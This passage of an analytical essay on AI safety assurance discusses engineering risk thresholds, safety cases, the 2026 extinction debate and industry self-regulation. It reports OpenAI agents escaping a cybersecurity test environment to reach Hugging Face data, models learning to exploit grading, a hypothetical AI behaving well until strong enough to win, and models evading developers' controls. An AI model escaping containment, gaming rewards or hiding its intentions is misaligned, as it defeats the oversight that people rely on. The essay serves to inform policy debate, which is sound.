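| 8. Make the assurance case | Argue that all of this is enough to put the aircraft into service |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure at step 7. They trace the accidents to failures at step 5, often caused by mistakes in the first four steps. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Checking software against its requirements does not help if the requirements omit the hazard.

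Foundation models make almost every step difficult. Their developers don't know the eventual application, so they can't properly carry out steps 1 to 5, and Bloomfield and Rushby assign that work to the companies that build applications. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works. Evaluators fall back on random testing and red teaming, which in Bloomfield and Rushby's view give very low confidence. In aviation, engineers may have to show that a critical failure will occur less than once in a billion hours, which they can't do just by applying everyday methods more diligently.

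Like Khlaaf, Bloomfield and Rushby define safety by a system's effects on its environment, think the laboratories consider too narrow a range of risks, and treat how much risk is tolerable as a social and political question. They warn that minor risks can become intolerable at scale. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in a million replies, a billion replies a day would include a thousand harmful ones.

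Bloomfield and Rushby are more willing than Khlaaf to work with worst cases. Nuclear engineers use "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, so that they don't have to analyse every smaller wave. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a similar approach plausible for foundation models, though they doubt it would be easy to find a set of events that covers every kind of harm. They would add detailed studies of representative applications, a compromise between Khlaaf's separate assessment for every use and the laboratories' focus on extremes. They also suggest adding other protections around a model, such as a simpler, well-tested monitor that checks its outputs.

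### Who decides what is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) base their criticism of the frameworks on the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts measure risks and society decides which ones to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the risk of everyday life, and a design target of one per 100 million. Khlaaf and West conclude that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public, which they call characteristic of an autocratic approach to risk.

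They also distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Democracies weigh both, but a framework limited to catastrophes covers only societal risk. A model whose bad medical advice killed a thousand people, each in a separate incident, might never cross a threshold.

The charge of autocracy is overstated. No legislature had set a risk threshold for these models, so a company could choose its own or have none. But Khlaaf and West are right that the public has not consented to a limit a company sets for itself, and that the company can change it at will.

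Under Google DeepMind's framework, a safety case would set the robustness target for a safeguard. Khlaaf and West object that a risk analysis should set the target, and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. Anthropic proposed "affirmative cases" that its models would not autonomously undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and West reply that nobody has defined "undermine", "autonomously" or "catastrophe" precisely enough to test such a claim. They worry that military officials will see the words "safety case" and assume that a system meets the standards those words normally imply.

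Khlaaf and West offer the safety integrity levels from conventional engineering as an example of a proper threshold. The lowest level allows a safety function to fail up to once in ten demands, and the highest allows no more than one failure in 10,000. Nobody can currently show that a language model's refusals meet the stricter limit, because the failure rate depends on how hard an attacker tries. Khlaaf had conceded in 2023 that the usual substitutes for such measurements do not yet work for machine learning. In practice, then, requiring such numbers would keep these models out of critical uses for now. Khlaaf and West come close to saying so about combat, where errors can also accumulate. If transcription, translation and target selection were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

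Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Buhl and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars often use this comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that the public would be 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by autonomous vehicles than of deaths caused by human drivers. That supports Khlaaf and West on what people will accept, but a hospital choosing between a classifier and a doctor can still use the human record.

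In the 2025 paper, Khlaaf and West concede that applying systematic safety thinking to capability evaluations can be constructive, and they cite the Codex framework as an example. They object when such evaluations replace a safety assessment of a particular use.

### Citations and parallel work

Khlaaf brought the 2023 paper into policy debates largely by citing it herself. Both Trail of Bits submissions cite it on the operational design domain. The 2025 paper cites it for the claims that "general" safety is intractable to assess, that AI researchers confuse safety with a system's intent, and that they misuse the term "red teaming". The NTIA's request for comments also cited Khlaaf, but for the 2020 report on verifiable claims that she co-wrote.

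Neither of the 2024 safety-case papers cites the 2023 paper. Buhl and colleagues do cite a set of safety-case templates for autonomous systems that Khlaaf wrote with Robin Bloomfield and others in 2021, partly as a way to reduce the cost of documentation. Bloomfield and Rushby cite nothing by Khlaaf, although Bloomfield had also worked with her on a 2019 article about assuring machine learning. Shared training in critical systems explains their agreement with her better than the influence of her 2023 paper does. Khlaaf and West cite an earlier 2024 report by Bloomfield and Rushby to support their claim that nobody can assess a model's safety in general.

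## The dispute over laboratory self-regulation in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier, partly by letting in more outside observers. All three statements appear in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) by Franzen, who worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

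In interviews and in an op-ed for *Nature*, Khlaaf argued that forecasts of extinction lack testable evidence, that unreliable AI in critical uses is the larger danger, and that AI companies need independent oversight with meaningful penalties. Readers can accept her view of oversight and reject the rest. Amodei, for example, fears a catastrophe and also wants outsiders to watch the laboratories.

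### Testing forecasts of extinction

Khlaaf told CNN on 17 September that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". According to the AI Now Institute, she had asked for evidence and concrete examples in the *Guardian* two days earlier. A journalist at Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint about Coxon's warning.

Seeing what happens would be a very weak test of a forecast like Hubinger's. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1%. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the first forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%. Someone who initially considered the two forecasts equally credible would now favour the second by only about 53 to 47.

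The published estimates also cover different outcomes. Some forecasters mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Amodei and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome".

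*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training data never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win. That may be true, but then good behaviour can never count against their theory.

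*Facing AI extinction* (2023) points out that no safe experiment can establish whether an AI system will kill everyone, and that people often dismiss the concern for this reason. Engineers in Khlaaf's own field can estimate the risk of accidents they can't safely test. Nuclear engineers, for example, break a meltdown into steps and estimate the probability of each, and they can test parts such as cooling pumps. If a pump fails once in 1,000 demands and an independent backup does the same, both will fail together about once in a million.

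Extinction scenarios rarely come with numbers like these, but people can at least spell out the steps. A team from the research organisation RAND tried this and described the work in Scientific American. The team doubted that forecasts of extinction by 2100, often between 0% and 10%, were much use to policymakers. It examined in detail whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and set aside whether one would want to.

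Two of the 2026 warnings are also specific enough to test in part. Amodei wrote that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. That would require an ability to break into networks, which testers can already measure. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. Researchers can check whether a model does this. Evidence that it does would not prove that a takeover is coming, but Christiano's argument would be much weaker if the behaviour disappeared as models became more capable.

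### Which danger is larger

Khlaaf called the extinction threat "fear-mongering" in a *Nature* news article on 22 September. She said she was far more concerned about AI's low reliability and accuracy in places where errors kill people. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care, and has made people who don't know the technology more likely to accept wrong answers.

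Her priorities have some support among researchers. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, what worried them most about AI. According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, the existential threat was not their main concern. But their answers don't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who gives it a 5% chance could still name disinformation first, because it is already happening.

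Extinction is Catastrophic on any scale, so on the risk matrix that Khlaaf's team used for Codex, the disagreement is about the letter assigned for frequency, which determines the risk level. In 2022 the team rated Codex's possible help with weapons 1E, which the military matrix counts as Medium. Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten would count as Frequent under the military's old sample figures, giving 1A, or High. Khlaaf has good grounds for saying that nobody has shown the letter should be A, but weak evidence for A doesn't show that it should be E.

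Engineers who follow MIL-STD-882E would not need to settle the dispute over the letter before acting, because the standard sets the level of software testing by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has, not by how probable the accident is. An AI agent that could cause a Catastrophic accident before anyone could intervene would need the standard's most thorough analysis and testing, however unlikely the accident seemed. This approach is a better argument for precaution than any of the percentages. Someone would still have to identify the accident and explain how the software could cause it, which is close to what Khlaaf asked for in the *Guardian*.

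Others would act sooner and on less evidence. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an international AI agency. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, the world has avoided nuclear disaster partly by luck and should prevent superintelligence outright instead of expecting companies to stop. Such a ban would need to define superintelligence, which is hard if, as Khlaaf objected in 2023, nobody knows how general AI would emerge.

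### The escape of OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test environment and reached data belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this well short of reaching Hugging Face's data". Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* also blames a chain of poor human decisions and calls for treating AI as engineering instead of mythology.

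OpenAI's later changes support this reading. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it said frontier training now runs with no live internet access. Disconnecting a dangerous system from the network is basic security engineering, and OpenAI could have done it earlier.

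But the quality of the engineering only partly explains the escape. A less capable model would not have got out of the same environment, so how strong the barrier must be depends on what the model can do. OpenAI now has its strongest models test the containment continually, which makes sense only if the company regards them as possible attackers. Isolation also works only while a model stays in the laboratory, since a customer who wants an agent to maintain a website has to let it connect to that website.

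The incident is useful evidence for both sides because it actually happened and investigators can examine its causes. But the available record is probably incomplete. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, note that the public knows about the summer's hacking failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from voluntary reports, because the number of unreported failures is unknown.

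### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of assessing uses

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their software. This case is harder to fit into Khlaaf's method than the Hugging Face intrusion, because the method starts from the intended use. Here the intended use was defensive, but the main hazard was that somebody would use the same ability to attack.

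In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, meaning to turn a known weakness into a working attack. The model Anthropic had in April was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos brought a practical gain in finding flaws. An organisation that had planned its defences around the trend would have had about seven months less to prepare than it expected, whatever uses Anthropic had written down for the model.

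Stating what a model is for also offers no protection once the wrong people have it. According to Just Security, reports emerged soon after the restricted release that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. The article supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model but calls it alarming that a government had to rely on a company's goodwill.

European law addresses this problem by regulating the model as well as its uses. As Just Security explains, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document what their models can do and to reduce systemic risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes the same distinction between high-risk applications and the systemic risks of frontier models. A hospital's triage tool is a high-risk application, while a model that can write working attacks poses a systemic risk even before anyone buys it.

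Khlaaf has used and recommended capability tests herself, so her position can accommodate this, although the 2023 paper doesn't. A hazard analysis of Mythos could start from such a test, list theft of the model among the hazards and set requirements for access. It would then assess the model as well as a use of it.

### Who would write the standards

On 15 September, a week before Khlaaf's op-ed appeared on 22 September, OpenAI said that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). The body would test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that the talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began before the September warnings and grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He wanted a US-led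 body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

The companies argue that industry practice can keep up with the technology. Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that standards developed by industry alongside government oversight could reduce cybersecurity risks without a "race to the bottom". Martin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* that OpenAI's Sam Altman also backed self-regulation, while calling the public's fears justified.

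Khlaaf had already told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. According to the AI Now Institute, she called it a "subversion of democratic processes" for laboratories to decide on risks with life-or-death consequences. She and West took this argument from Chauncey Starr in 2025, and here she applies it to a standards body. In her op-ed she pointed to aviation and banking, where companies face independent oversight and meaningful penalties.

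The comparison with FINRA supports Khlaaf's case more than the companies'. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes that such bodies can play a limited role but cannot replace public oversight. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* proposes a supervised version for AI, which could require expert red teaming before release. A body run day to day by the industry would meet much of Khlaaf's demand if it had real sanctions and a public supervisor, but without them it would only add to the promises companies have already made.

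Independence from political control matters as well as independence from the companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standard-setting and auditing because he distrusts a regulator controlled by the White House. Khlaaf's examples don't remove that worry. Aviation oversight is also less independent from companies than her comparison suggests, since the US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

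Other industries suggest how involved governments should be in auditing AI. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. Governments tend to be more involved when the information is sensitive, checking is expensive, the risk is uncertain and outsiders could get hurt, all of which are true of frontier models.

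Distrust is also a practical obstacle to self-regulation. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that most people agree the industry needs oversight, but few trust the companies or the safety advocates who come from inside them. A body that the companies create would therefore struggle to reassure the public.

### From promises to rules

Anthropic's policy shows how weak a voluntary commitment can be. In February 2026 the company dropped the unilateral commitments to pause that it had first made in 2023. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* attributes the change to competition. A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, who continue to build the dangerous systems. No regulator could penalise Anthropic, because it had broken no rule. The same reasoning supports Khlaaf's call for penalties and Amodei's call for companies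 to slow down together.

OpenAI moved closer to Khlaaf's methods. In November it said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Decisions that once depended on a score in four risk areas now include a structured argument. But the stages are defined by who has access to the model, and Khlaaf wants a safety case to address what people will do with it. A company can also write a careful safety case and then accept the remaining risk on the public's behalf.

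Outside auditors could check such a case. In January Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest involves continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Unlike safety integrity levels, they rate the audit rather than the system, so an audit at the highest level could conclude with high confidence that a model is unsafe. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is tolerable and what happens to a company that exceeds it.

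In October, Anthropic offered Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to a Politico report quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026). Merchant calls the bill "a bad joke".

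Unlike the voluntary frameworks, the law includes a penalty that a company could not waive, but it would not cover the harms Khlaaf considers most urgent. It would not apply to a medical chatbot that killed 60 patients through wrong doses, because that is not one of the three listed causes. Those who fear extinction should also be troubled by the word "imminent". They argue that governments must act on a risk with no failure record and no known date, and a government lawyer would struggle to prove in court that such a risk was imminent.
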